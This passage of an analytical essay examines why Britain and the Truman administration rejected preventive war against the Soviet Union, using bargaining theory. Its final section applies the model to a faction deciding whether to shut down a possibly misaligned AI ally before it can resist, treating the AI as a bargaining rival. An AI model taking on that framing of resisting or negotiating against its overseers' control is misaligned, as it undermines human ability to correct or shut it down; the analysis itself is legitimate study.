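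The shortage was only partly a choice. In 1946 technical trouble threatened to close at least part of the plant at Hanford, Washington, that made plutonium for the bombs. American Diplomacy adds that Groves was struggling to keep the parts of the Manhattan Project he needed to make more bombs. More money and urgency would have helped him, but he would still have had to solve the technical problems.

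The Americans would also have had trouble finding their targets. They had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949, according to Battle, and got much of their information by interviewing former soldiers who had fought there. Aerial photography was not much help because, as Farquhar explains, the jets of the time could not fly far enough, and the converted bombers that could were too slow and flew too low to be safe. Even in April 1950, Strategic Air Command had enough information to attack only 60 of the 123 targets in Offtackle, regardless of how many bombs it had.

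The comparison with Japan is weak. By August 1945 Japan had lost most of its navy and merchant fleet, American bombers had burned many of its cities, and the Soviet Union had just attacked it. In 1948 the Soviet Union had the strongest army in Europe and could have responded to an atomic attack by occupying Paris.

The Harmon committee's findings are the best evidence that more bombs alone would not have been enough. The committee assumed that every bomb in Trojan would reach its target, which was more than the air force could have managed at any time during the monopoly, yet it still expected the Soviet army to advance and the Soviet government to keep fighting. To prevent that, the United States would have needed far more bombs or a large army in Germany, and American voters and soldiers had made it very hard to keep such an army there. Stalin would also have noticed these preparations.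 His bomb project had been a crash programme since August 1945, so he may not have been able to speed it up much, but he could have kept more soldiers in uniform.

The United States would probably have won in the end. Its economy was much larger, Soviet bombers could do little to its factories, and the loss of fuel would eventually have crippled the Soviet army. But Holloway finds that neither American nor Soviet planners in these years expected the bomb to win a world war by itself. American planners expected to lose Western Europe before winning, and Russell was unusual among the advocates of preventive war in accepting that loss.

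## Why did the Truman administration refuse?

On 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb and ordered a new study of American aims in peace and war. The resulting paper, *NSC 68* (1950), reached him in April and contains the most explicit official rejection of preventive war from his presidency. *NSC 68* considers war as one of four courses open to the United States, along with continuing existing policy, withdrawing into the Western Hemisphere, and rearming quickly.

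Paul Nitze, who headed the State Department's planning staff, led the drafting of NSC-68. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he wanted to start a campaign for much higher military spending. He had about $50 billion a year in mind but left the figure out because other officials would not have agreed to a paper that contained it. Nitze was arguing for rapid rearmament and had a strong reason to make the alternatives look bad, but he and his colleagues still took the case for war seriously.

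### War as an option

NSC 68 first set out the case for preventive war. Supporters argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and had held back from all-out force only because that suited it. Some added that democracies could not mobilise properly except in the crisis of a war. NSC 68 called this "a powerful argument in the light of history", but found the considerations against war compelling.

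NSC-68 objected on military grounds that the United States could attack only with atomic weapons. Such an attack could deal a powerful blow, but it would not make the Kremlin surrender, and Soviet forces could still take most or all of Europe and Asia. A long war would follow, from which Western Europe might never fully recover. The Harmon committee had reached much the same view of atomic bombing a year earlier.

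The political objection was that even an American victory would leave serious problems. NSC 68 predicted that many people would doubt the war had been just, and that more would do so in Western Europe than in the United States, partly because the Soviet occupiers would have killed the most outspoken anti-communists. Washington would then need the doubters' help to build a new international order. NSC 68 also argued that beating the Soviet army would not defeat communism, and that something like the Soviet system would soon return unless the West also won the contest of ideas.

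NSC-68 objected to a surprise attack on moral grounds, saying it would be "repugnant to many Americans". The public would probably support the war once it had begun, but responsibility for starting it would be "morally corrosive". An earlier chapter of the paper gives the underlying principle that a free society may use force only as a last resort, when the necessity is so clear that the overwhelming majority accepts it.

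That principle did not obviously forbid an attack. The drafters allowed force against a society trying to impose its will on others, and they believed the Soviet Union was doing that. They doubted that most people would see an attack as necessary. Much of the moral objection was therefore a prediction about American and European opinion, and it would have been somewhat weaker if opinion had changed.

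NSC 68 also made an exception for an attack that was "demonstrably in the nature of a counter-attack" to a blow already on its way or about to fall. It called for American forces to strike before the Soviet blow landed, if possible. It therefore rejected preventive war but kept the option of a pre-emptive strike, as the Bikini board had wanted, but without the law the board had proposed.

The drafters dealt with an ultimatum in half a sentence, writing that their government was "not prepared to threaten the use" of its atomic lead to force an agreement. They listed this among the "present realities" and gave no reason for it. The omission matters because Russell and Churchill had both recommended a threat, and the military objection to war does not apply to a threat that works.

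Truman did not adopt the report in April. He signed it only after North Korea invaded South Korea in June, according to *America's Cold Warrior*. Truman's secretary of the navy did more than any other official to bring the idea of preventive war to the public.

### Matthews and Anderson

On 25 August 1950, while American and allied troops were defending a small corner of South Korea, Francis Matthews spoke at the 150th anniversary of the Boston naval shipyard. He reminded his audience that the American revolutionaries had become "aggressors for freedom" by starting a war with Britain. He wanted their descendants to become "aggressors for peace" and to declare that they would accept "even the price of instituting a war" to make other countries cooperate. *What Are We Waiting For*, an account of the controversy that followed, notes that Matthews knew he was asking Americans to break with democratic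 tradition, but he told them they could not refuse this role.

*The New York Times* put the speech on its front page the next day. The State Department quickly disowned it, but Matthews kept his job until the following year, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland.

General Orvil Anderson was treated more harshly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Maj. Gen. Orvil A. Anderson* describes how he chose the targets for a week of concentrated raids on Germany in February 1944. He had run the Air War College in Alabama since 1947. Days after Matthews's speech, he told a newspaper that he could break up the Soviet Union's five atomic bomb centres in a week if ordered to. The Harmon committee had found that the Americans did not know enough about these plants to target them.

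General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the air force, removed Anderson from the college. TIME reported that Anderson was reassigned to a wing in Texas that trained aircraft mechanics and had "nothing to do with global strategy".

In Gentile's account, Anderson lost his post because he had publicly challenged the policy of containing the Soviet Union and had terrified the public. The publicity seems to have mattered more than the opinion, because General George Kenney had expressed a similar opinion in a letter to Vandenberg four months earlier and kept his command. Kenney (1950) headed the Air University, which included Anderson's college, and had just attended the conference at which Strategic Air Command explained how it would attack the Soviet Union. He wrote that the United States should "take the offensive as soon as possible", and that this would not be a preventive war because the two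 countries were already at war. He stayed in command until he retired in 1951.

Kenney and *NSC 68* agreed that the Soviet army would overrun Europe if war came. Kenney considered the current war plan, Offtackle, "decidedly unrealistic" because it relied on a second Normandy landing against an enemy with atomic bombs. He concluded that the United States should not wait for the Soviets to strike first, whereas *NSC 68* argued against starting a war that would begin with the loss of Europe.

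The main disagreement was over whether bombing could make Moscow give in. Kenney wrote that a well-executed attack "may be sufficient", which is a weak basis for starting a world war. When he considered the danger of waiting, he insisted that planners "must deal with possibilities" and thought the Soviets might have as many as 300 atomic bombs by mid-1952, far more than the CIA expected. He compared a hopeful case for attacking with the worst case for waiting, which made attacking look much better than it was.

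### What Truman said

Truman gave his public answer in a radio broadcast on 1 September 1950, which the Truman Library (1950) has published. Most of the speech was about Korea. Near the end he listed eight American beliefs and aims, and the seventh was that "we do not believe in aggressive or preventive war". He called such war "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States". He then said that the country was arming only for defence, and that a strong and united West could discourage new aggression.

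Truman would probably have had to say this whatever he privately thought. He was asking Congress and the public to nearly double the armed forces, from about 1.5 million people to almost 3 million. He was also thanking other UN members for promising troops and urging the Chinese to stay out of the war. He would have lost much of this support if he had seemed to be planning an attack on Moscow.

In October 1950 Truman told the United Nations that his government believed another great war could be prevented (Truman Library, 1950). If he was right, the advocates' strongest argument failed, because it assumed that a worse war would come later if the United States did not start one now.

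Truman was blunter in his memoirs. He wrote that many people in the military had wanted a preventive war, but "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was writing after deterrence had become the established policy, whereas the planners of the late 1940s had thought mainly about how to win. This is fair, but the memoirs are at least consistent with what Truman said and did in 1950.

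### Would the attack have failed?

Historians and political scientists have offered several explanations for the refusal. The simplest is that the attack would not have worked, which fits the years up to 1950 very well. *NSC 68* put the military objection first, stating that the case for war rested on the assumption that the United States could strike hard enough to gain a decisive advantage. The war plans gave no assurance that it could.

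Secrecy helps explain why some people outside the government were much keener on preventive war. *What Are We Waiting For* describes letters to Matthews from Americans who thought of atomic bombs as "silver bullets" and did not know how few the country had or how hard they were to deliver. One admirer, Edwin Hopkins of New York, sent him the words of a marching song he had written called "What Are We Waiting For".

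But some people who knew about the shortages still wanted to attack, including Kenney, who had sat through the briefings. Someone who is certain that war is coming may prefer to fight now, even at poor odds, if they expect the odds to get worse. Military weakness could therefore be a decisive reason against attacking only for officials who thought that peace might last.

### Did Americans think it wrong to strike first?

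The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in 1992 that democracies do not fight preventive wars, and that they instead seek an agreement with a rising rival or form a defensive alliance against it. Scott Silverstone later argued more narrowly that a norm against preventive war kept American leaders from seriously pursuing it in the early Cold War. The Office of Net Assessment reaches a similar conclusion, that the most important reason for the refusal was probably "the strong moral aversion in the United States to initiating war".

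The best evidence for a norm against preventive war comes from the people who wanted war. Anderson described an attack on Soviet bombers as defence, and Kenney denied that his offensive would be a preventive war. Matthews spent much of his speech explaining why Americans should accept being aggressors. They would not have chosen their words so carefully unless they expected their listeners to object.

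The same evidence shows how easily people could get around the norm. *Embracing the Bomb* (Cillessen 1997), a study of air force officers, finds that they were sure America would never fight an unjust war, so they thought that whatever was militarily necessary was also morally permissible. They assumed that the aggressor would be someone else and that elected civilians would give the orders. An officer who thought this way could accept an attack on the Soviet Union once the president called it defensive.

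Jack Levy, another political scientist, disputed the claim that democracies don't fight preventive wars, citing cases in which they had acted on preventive motives. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a strong example, since a president argued openly for it and most Americans supported him at the time. The norm against preventive war may have been strong in 1950 and weaker by 2003, which is roughly what Silverstone believes. If so, something about American opinion in those years stopped Truman, rather than democracy alone. The letters to Matthews suggest that opinion was divided.

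One Cold War advocate of preventive war was a member of the Truman administration, another ran the Air University, and Nitze's team thought their argument deserved a proper answer. History News Network's *The Immorality of Preventive War* understates how seriously others took these advocates by presenting them as simply dismissed.

It is hard to tell whether morality or prudence led officials to refuse in 1950, because both were reasons to avoid war. Officials who believed that an attack would fail never had to decide whether they would have rejected one that was likely to succeed. The British Chiefs of Staff did not have to answer that question in 1945 either.

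### Was there a better way to wait?

Another explanation is that the government preferred an alternative that did not require war. George Kennan set it out in a 1947 *Foreign Affairs* article signed "X". He compared Soviet policy to a stream that fills every space open to it and stops where it meets a barrier. He argued that Soviet leaders had no timetable and could accept a retreat. If the West blocked their advances firmly for ten or fifteen years, the Soviet system might break up or become milder.

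Kennan's article probably influenced the refusal less than its fame suggests. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *Making Grand Strategy* (1999), traces the main decisions back to the Potsdam conference of July 1945. There Secretary of State James Byrnes accepted that the Soviets would dominate the areas their armies held, while the Western powers would keep them out of the rest of Europe. The United States would not fight over Eastern Europe. American leaders had accepted this division before anyone in Washington made a serious case for using the bomb to change it.

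Some people who rejected war did not share Kennan's calm view of Stalin. Nitze thought that the Soviets were becoming more willing to take risks, and his team wrote that the West's relative military strength was declining. They rejected the closing-window argument for an attack because they believed that the United States could reverse the decline. The free world had, in their words, "an economic and military potential far superior" to that of the Soviet Union and its satellites, but had not turned it into armies and weapons.

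The United States in 1950 could get stronger by spending money, and its government tripled military spending in the next budget year. Britain did not have that option in 1945, because it was almost bankrupt and Churchill could not stop Canadian and American troops from going home. A country that can prolong its military advantage has much less reason to go to war before losing it.

Trachtenberg argues that *NSC 68* was not a defensive document at all. Its drafters wanted to build an advantage so large that Moscow would retreat without a fight, and to "roll back" Soviet power through "calculated and gradual coercion". Nitze later described the strategy as one of "taking increased risks of general war". On this reading, the drafters rejected an attack in 1950 but hoped to press the Soviets much harder a few years later. That is closer to Russell's early faith in threats than to Kennan's patience,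 although the drafters set no deadline and proposed no ultimatum.

### The British airfields

The last explanation is that America's allies, above all Britain with its airfields, would not have agreed to a war. The most vivid record of British fear is the top secret paper *Where Are We Going?*, which Vice Admiral Longley-Cook (1951) wrote in July 1951, near the end of his three years as director of naval intelligence.

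Longley-Cook did not believe that Stalin intended to start a general war. British intelligence had been saying so since 1948, while warning that the Soviets might fight if American and German rearmament frightened them enough. He thought the greater danger was that the United States would start a preventive war and drag its allies into it.

Longley-Cook's main evidence was an intelligence conference in Washington in October 1950. The American team wanted to decide how close war was before discussing the evidence. They expected the danger to be greatest around 1952, while the British saw little sign that the Soviets would be ready to risk a major war before 1955. The Americans eventually signed a joint assessment but, by his account, altered it as soon as the British had left. He had also met influential Americans who talked of an "ultimatum from strength", and many more who wanted to smash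 the Russians as soon as they could.

Longley-Cook was right that Americans had a date in mind for war. In his letter to Vandenberg, Kenney had also treated 1 July 1952 as the probable start of a third world war. But the official American forecasts concerned a Soviet attack, and a military staff needs a date to plan its forces around, as the Unthinkable planners did in 1945. Longley-Cook saw that people who expect war in 1952 may start to ask why they should let the enemy choose the day. His naval attaché in Washington had heard Americans ask this.

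Longley-Cook wanted Britain to tell the American public that the United States could not use British territory or expect British support unless the Soviet Union attacked first. Failing that, Britain could back Truman's statements against preventive war. He also predicted that such a war would rescue Stalin at home, because Soviet citizens would defend their own soil with a determination they would never show in a campaign abroad.

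The paper is limited evidence of British policy. The minister who later passed it to Churchill noted that it contained only Longley-Cook's personal views, that the Admiralty had never formally considered it, and that someone had ordered all other copies destroyed. Attlee had been "very interested" but was about to fight an election. Churchill, back in office, read it before a visit to America and called it "the usual communist approach to British intellectuals". He wanted officials to keep "a sharp eye" on Longley-Cook, but asked to see the paper again three months later.

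The paper is even weaker evidence that the allies stopped Truman. Longley-Cook feared that the Americans might go ahead "however firmly" the allies objected, so he cannot have thought Britain had a reliable veto. Kenney was already looking for an alternative to British bases. He expected to lose every base across the Atlantic in a war that began in 1952, and wanted airfields in Iceland, which he thought would be more valuable than Britain and easier to defend.

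Washington did consider allied opinion, though mostly as one of the drawbacks of war. *NSC 68* said that for Western Europeans total war would begin with Soviet occupation, and it expressed concern that frightened allies would drift into neutrality. If the United States had started such a war, it might have destroyed the alliance it was trying to protect.

### After the monopoly

If Truman had refused only because the United States was too weak, American policy should have changed once the country rearmed. The rearmament that followed the outbreak of the Korean War is a rough test of this. Trachtenberg finds that the military balance took two full years to shift, and by then Truman was about to leave office. The American nuclear stockpile passed a thousand bombs in 1953. Trachtenberg also finds, in his work on American strategy between 1949 and 1954, that interest in preventive action lasted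 into the early 1950s. *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) follows the question up to 1955.

In January 1952, sixteen months after telling the country that preventive war was for dictators, even Truman imagined threatening Moscow with war. With the Korean peace talks stalled, he wrote a private note about a ten-day ultimatum, followed by all-out war and the destruction of Soviet and Chinese cities if it failed. He never sent an ultimatum, and he may only have been venting his frustration.

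Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, raised the idea more calmly. In September 1953, a month after the Soviets tested their first thermonuclear device, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of an endless arms race. He suggested that if the cost became unbearable, the government might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment it could choose.

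These documents fit the claim that American leaders found preventive war repellent and needed an overwhelming reason to start one. They are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that a norm kept leaders from considering it. The military explanation is also not enough on its own after 1952. By then the United States could do far more damage than in 1948, although the Soviets could answer with atomic bombs of their own, at least against Europe. Allies still objected, but longer-ranged bombers were making foreign airfields less important.

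The belief among American leaders that they had a tolerable alternative to war best explains the whole period. During the American atomic monopoly, when using the bomb might otherwise have been most tempting, the main reason against war was that the United States was too weak. By the time it was strong enough to reconsider, it had allies, troops in Europe and a large lead in atomic weapons, and it could keep all three without attacking anyone. Advocates of preventive war had predicted that a Soviet Union with atomic bombs would attack the West or force it to submit, and every year in which it did neither made that harder to believe. In January 1955, more than five years after the first Soviet test, Eisenhower approved a national policy statement that rejected preventive war.

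## When does bargaining theory predict a preventive war, and does it fit these cases?

A war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some division of it would always leave both better off than fighting. The political scientist Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that governments sometimes fail to agree on one partly because they hide how strong they are and how willing they are to fight. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' estimate without revealing how it planned to win.

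Two sides that know everything about each other can still fight if one of them is growing stronger and cannot bind itself to keep an agreement. This is the *commitment problem*. In Fearon's account, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it expects an attack later. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger the Austro-Hungarian Empire, even without attacking it. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

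In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found that pre-emptive strikes and preventive wars share a mechanism, in which the side that waits ends up weaker. A side that keeps negotiating gives its enemy the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the enemy. In a preventive war, the shift takes longer.

### The best offer a rising rival can make

Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 1 every year, such as control of a disputed region. They value next year's prize at *d* times this year's, where *d* is between 0 and 1. The prize for all time is then worth 1/(1 − *d*), which is 10 if *d* is 0.9.

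Each year they can divide the prize or fight, and the winner of a war keeps the whole prize for good. In this model *p* is the declining side's chance of winning if it fights now, and *q* is its chance in any later year. War costs the declining side *c1* and the rising side *c2*, and each pays only once. The condition for war follows in five steps:

1. To the declining side, war now is worth *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c1*.
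2. From next year, the rising side can get (1 − *q*)/(1 − *d*) − *c2* by fighting. It will break any promise that leaves it with less.
3. The most the declining side can count on from next year is whatever remains of the total, which is *q*/(1 − *d*) + *c2*.
4. This year the rising side can give up the whole prize, worth 1. Its best believable offer is therefore 1 + *d* × [*q*/(1 − *d*) + *c2*].
5. If war now is worth more than that offer, no peaceful bargain can hold.

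Rearranging the terms gives the condition for war:

(*p* − *dq*)/(1 − *d*) > 1 + *c1* + *d* × *c2*

The left side of the inequality is large when the declining state is strong now and will be weak later. The right side is large when war would do great damage. Damage to the rising state counts too, because a state that would suffer badly in a later war can believably promise more to avoid one.

If *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.7, *q* = 0.3 and war costs each side 1, the left side of the inequality is 4.3 and the right side is 2.9, so the model predicts war. War is worth 6 to the declining side and 2 to the rising side. Both would do better with a permanent 65 to 35 split of the prize, worth 6.5 and 3.5. But from next year the rising side could get 6 by fighting, so it would no longer accept 3.5. The best offer the declining side can believe is worth only 4.6 to it.

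If the war costs the declining side 3 instead of 1, the right-hand side rises to 4.9 and a peaceful bargain becomes possible. A bargain also becomes possible if the declining side's chance of winning now is only 0.5, because the left-hand side falls to 2.3. So a side that expects to get weaker can still have no good reason to fight if war would be very costly or if it is already too weak.

The two sides may still go to war even when a bargain is possible. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising side sets the terms every year and later offers its rival only just enough to prevent a war. The right-hand side of the condition then falls to 1 + *c1* × (1 − *d*). That is 1.3 in the example with the costlier war and 1.1 in the example with the weaker army, so both now end in war. Whether these examples end in peace therefore depends on how fully the rising side will use its later strength.

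### Doubt about the rival's weapons

In the argument so far, the rising side grows stronger without choosing to, as a country does when its economy grows. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts of power come from a decision to arm. If a rival can see a country arming, the threat of preventive war deters that country from arming, and peace holds. If a country can arm in secret, it may hope to finish its weapons before anyone can stop it. A rival that suspects this may attack without conclusive evidence, and so may attack a country that is not building the weapon, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

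American leaders had no such doubt about the Soviet Union. They knew it was trying to build a bomb, but not how close it was, according to Bas and Coe's *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012). By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, a visible bomb project should have led Moscow to stop or Washington to attack. Neither happened, probably because war would have been too damaging to the United States for a threat to attack to be believable. Truman did at least think of attacking. In a June 1946 note to himself, quoted by Bas and Coe, he wrote, "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand—drop one on Stalin".

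Bas and Coe think he did nothing partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer. A small change to the first example shows why this matters. Let *s* be the chance that the shift in power comes by next year. If the declining side accepts the whole prize this year and then decides again, it will find itself weaker with chance *s* and be able to count on 4. Otherwise it can still fight a war worth 6. Waiting is then worth up to

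1 + 0.9 × [4*s* + 6 × (1 − *s*)] = 6.4 − 1.8*s*

This is better than fighting now if *s* is below about 22 per cent, meaning the shift is on average at least four and a half years away. The example that led to war when the shift was certain can therefore end in peace when the date is uncertain and probably distant. *Peaceful Uncertainty* makes a similar point about the research as a whole, finding that models in which states know the coming shift in advance predict too many wars.

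Groves expected the monopoly to last about twenty years, and in July 1949 the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was four years away. But bad forecasts cannot fully explain why the United States did not attack. After the Soviet test, American leaders knew how fast their rival could work and could see that its small arsenal would grow, yet they still refused to attack.

### Britain's chances in 1945

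Any numbers for Britain are guesses. The planners gave no odds, but they thought a quick success extremely doubtful and Brooke thought success impossible, so a 20 per cent chance of winning is generous. If the Western armies went home, as Churchill feared, the chance might have fallen to 5 per cent. Suppose that to avoid the fighting Britain would have given up three years of complete success over Poland, and the Soviet Union one year.

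The left side is then 1.55 and the right side is 4.9, so the condition for war is far from met. Even if waiting had left Britain with no chance of winning, it would have needed roughly even odds in July 1945 to make fighting worthwhile. Churchill was right that Britain's odds were getting worse, but Britain had little to lose from the decline.

On these guesses, war was worth less than nothing to Britain (2 − 3 = −1). Stalin therefore did not need to make concessions over Poland to avoid war, and he made hardly any. Churchill's hope for an early showdown depended on a threat that his own Chiefs of Staff did not believe in.

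The model also overstates the attacker's gains by assuming that the winner keeps the prize forever. Brooke later asked what would happen after a victory, when the Allied soldiers wanted to go home. If the declining side in the first example were certain to win but its victory lasted only three years, war would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 − 1 = 1.71 to it, far less than the 4.6 the rising side could believably offer.

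### The United States during its monopoly

The American case is closer, and the result depends on whose guesses go into the formula. The table uses *d* = 0.9 throughout. All the other inputs are guesses too, chosen to reflect what the planners and advocates believed.

| Case | *p* | *q* | *c1* | *c2* | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, July 1945 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 3 | 1 | 1.55 | 4.9 | peace possible |
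| United States, 1948, on a planner's view | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 6.7 | peace possible |
| United States, 1948, on an advocate's view | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.7 | war |

Evidence from the time supports the planner's numbers. In mid-1948 the United States could get only two atomic bombs ready each day, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the monopoly years. When LeMay took over Strategic Air Command later that year and ordered a simulated attack, no crew hit its target. Over 303 practice runs, half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet from the aiming point. That error is more than three times what the Harmon committee assumed, and it lowers the chance of hitting a target from about 85 per cent to 16 per cent.

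A preventive war was also likely to bring heavy losses. In November 1948 Truman approved a policy paper that estimated the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in about six months. Other American estimates were as short as two months.

Waiting a year during the monopoly also made the United States stronger, because its atomic stockpile grew more than tenfold between 1947 and 1949. An attack was likely to work better a year later if the Soviet Union still had no bomb. It therefore made sense for a government that trusted the CIA's forecast to keep waiting right up to August 1949.

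The formula predicts war too readily when governments are very patient. It assumes that the sides suffer the losses from war once but enjoy the prize for ever, so a very patient government would hardly notice the losses. If *d* is 0.99, the formula predicts war even with the planner's numbers. Powell suggests the more natural assumption that war destroys a fixed share of the prize in every future year. For very patient sides, a 20-point fall in the chance of winning then leads to war only if the fighting would destroy less than a sixth of the prize's value. A war that ruined Western Europe and dozens of Soviet cities would probably have destroyed more than that.

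However, under Fearon's harsher assumption about later bargaining, the planner's numbers also imply war, by 2.4 to 1.3. The American decision therefore depended heavily on what Moscow would do with its new strength. Waiting was reasonable for someone who shared Kennan's view that Stalin was cautious, but anyone who expected Stalin to exploit every advantage had a much stronger reason to fight.

### Concessions and ultimatums

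If the theory is right, the weaker side should give way while it is still weak. Soviet conduct fits this prediction fairly well outside Eastern Europe. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* gives examples from the monopoly years. Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan in August 1945 and dropped the matter when Truman refused. His troops left Iran in May 1946, two months late, after the Iranians had gone to the United Nations. He also gave up a demand to share control of the Turkish Straits. In 1948 he blockaded West Berlin, but accepted defeat when the Western powers flew in supplies.

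*The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to the American bomb, but finds little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed an atomic attack in their decisions over Berlin. Stalin's country was also recovering from a ruinous war, and he had other reasons to avoid a new one. He did not give up Eastern Europe or his bomb project, the two things advocates of an ultimatum most wanted from him.

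The bomb was especially hard to bargain over because it was itself a source of power. Giving it up would have weakened the Soviet Union in every later dispute, and the United States could not have committed itself to making no further demands. Fearon showed in later work, which Powell discusses, that two sides can settle such disputes peacefully through a series of small concessions, as long as each one changes the balance of power only slightly. A large, sudden change can make them fight instead. Russell's ultimatum would have required such a change, since a country either can build atomic bombs or cannot.

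Secrecy was another obstacle to an ultimatum. Soviet leaders feared the American bomb in private but made light of it in public, so an American president could not easily tell how frightened Stalin was. Stalin would have had just as much trouble telling a real ultimatum from a bluff. Russell was confident in 1947 that a threat would work and lost that confidence in 1948. Both times he was guessing at what Stalin thought, and Stalin had strong reasons to hide it.

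Powell also describes a route to war that doesn't involve broken promises, in which a state may attack because maintaining its defences forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Eisenhower made a similar point when he wrote to Dulles in 1953 about the cost of an endless arms race, but he decided that the United States could bear it.

### Were the advocates wrong?

The advocates were right that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, but most of them were wrong about what would follow. Kenney expected a world war to start around July 1952, and in 1948 Russell expected either war or submission. The Soviet Union had atomic bombs for 42 years, never used one in war, did not conquer Western Europe and broke up in 1991. Kennan's prediction that the Soviet system might mellow or collapse was much more accurate, although this took about forty years rather than the ten or fifteen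 he suggested.

One peaceful outcome cannot show that the danger was small. If the risk of atomic war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 42 years would have been 66 per cent. At 2 per cent a year it would have been 43 per cent, and at 20 per cent a year less than one in ten thousand. The long peace is therefore strong evidence against the view that war was almost certain within a few years, but only weak evidence against the view that there was a modest risk every year.

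*War Is in the Error Term* goes further and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin landed heads. The conditions that lead some states to war also exist between states that stay at peace. The comparison probably overstates the role of chance in the American decision, since officials had clear reasons not to attack, but it fairly describes some later crises. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet forces on the island had tactical nuclear weapons that American leaders did not know about, and an invasion could have led to their use.

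The bargaining model leaves out the advocates' greatest fear, a later atomic war that nobody manages to prevent. A modest yearly risk of such a war could have been enough to justify an attack. Bas and Coe find that expecting such wars makes preventive war more likely. Let *K* be the expected loss from them, from next year on, to both sides together. This loss reduces what the two sides have to share and adds *d* × *K* to the left side of the condition. On the planner's numbers for 1948, the United States should then have attacked if *K* was more than about 4.8. If a later atomic war would have meant a loss of 50 to the two sides together, or five times everything they were competing for, a risk of just over 1 per cent a year would have been enough.

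That result assumes that an American victory would have ended the danger for good, which is hard to believe. The bombing might not even have stopped the Soviet atomic programme, and the United States would have had to police a huge and hostile country for decades. If war had removed only half the risk, the risk would have had to be about 2.3 per cent a year. The figure of 50 and the costs of a war in 1948 are also guesses.

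Given what they knew, officials were probably right to reject preventive war. They could be confident that a war would be terrible for Europe, but much less confident that it would be quick, that it would stop the Soviet bomb programme, or that peace would fail without it. This judgement does not depend on how the Cold War ended, so it would still hold if the Cuban missile crisis had gone badly.

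Others judge the policy by its results, but they disagree about what those are. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, written after almost seventy years without a nuclear attack, holds that fear of these weapons has grown out of proportion to the danger. In a more cautious 2008 study for the Office of Net Assessment, an author at the University of Maryland expects that if nobody has used a nuclear weapon by 2045, people will think a preventive war in the 1940s would have been "criminally unnecessary". If cities are destroyed before then, the case for having fought one will look much stronger. The author also argues that the Soviet bomb made it easier for other countries to get their own, so the 1940s may have been the best time to stop the spread.

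An attack would not have settled the argument either. A state that removes a threat may also destroy the evidence that the threat was real, a point made in the study for the Office of Net Assessment. If the United States had fought in 1948 and then enjoyed forty years of peace, critics could have said the peace would have come anyway.

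## Would a human faction gain by turning on a powerful AI ally early?

Suppose a state or company has beaten its human rivals with the help of an AI that designed its weapons, broke into enemy networks and now runs much of its economy. Some of its leaders suspect that the AI is misaligned. They control the data centres, so they can still shut the AI down or restrict it, but they expect to lose that ability within a few years. They see no sign that the AI is about to act against them, so shutting it down would be analogous to a preventive war rather than a pre-emptive strike.

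The faction's position resembles Churchill's in May 1945, but it has two advantages he lacked. A successful shutdown might take hours and kill nobody. The faction also has some control over how fast its ally grows, because the AI needs chips, electricity and, for now, engineers. But the faction may depend on the AI for its income and defence, whereas Britain could manage without Soviet help in Europe once Germany had surrendered.

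Turning against a weak AI is routine. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that software companies regularly replace old versions of their products. An owner whose AI shares 40 per cent of the owner's goals would do better with one that shares 80 per cent. Owners have no real choice if their AI could reliably defeat humanity. The faction's problem arises between these extremes, when the AI has some chance of resisting and neither side can be sure of winning.

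### What the faction would lose with the AI

In the bargaining model, the faction is the declining side, so it gains by striking if striking is worth more to it than the best offer the AI can credibly make. As before, the prize is worth 1 per year and 10 if held forever. But the AI's work produces much of the prize, so the faction would destroy part of it by shutting the AI down.

Let *v* be the share of the prize that the faction would still have without the AI, and *w* the share that the AI could produce without people. The faction's chance of winning is *p* now and *q* later, and a fight costs the faction *c1* and the AI *c2*. Striking now is then worth

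10 × *p* × *v* − *c1*

and the AI's best believable offer is worth

1 + 0.9 × [10 × (1 − (1 − *q*) × *w*) + *c2*]

Suppose a shutdown has a 95 per cent chance of working now and a 10 per cent chance later, and a fight lowers the faction's payoff by 0.5 and the AI's by 1. These numbers are guesses, chosen to show what matters most.

| Situation | *v* | *w* | Strike now | Best offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
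| Faction does just as well without the AI | 1 | 1 | 9 | 2.8 | strike |
| AI provides half of what the faction has | 0.5 | 1 | 4.25 | 2.8 | strike |
| Same, but rivals have a 40% chance of coming back | 0.3 | 1 | 2.35 | 2.8 | bargain possible |
| AI provides half, and needs people for half its own output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 6.85 | bargain possible |

Under these guesses, the faction gains by striking unless the AI provides about two-thirds of everything the faction has. This answer can change if the faction beat its rivals only because of the AI, since shutting the AI down might let them recover and threaten the faction again. Similarly, members of wartime coalitions are less likely to fight each other while the enemy they defeated remains strong.

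The offers in the table are the most the AI could believably promise. If it later used its full strength, the faction could count on little beyond this year's prize and would do better to strike in all four situations. The faction's best choice therefore depends largely on how the AI would treat people it no longer feared, which the faction doesn't know.

### How long can it wait?

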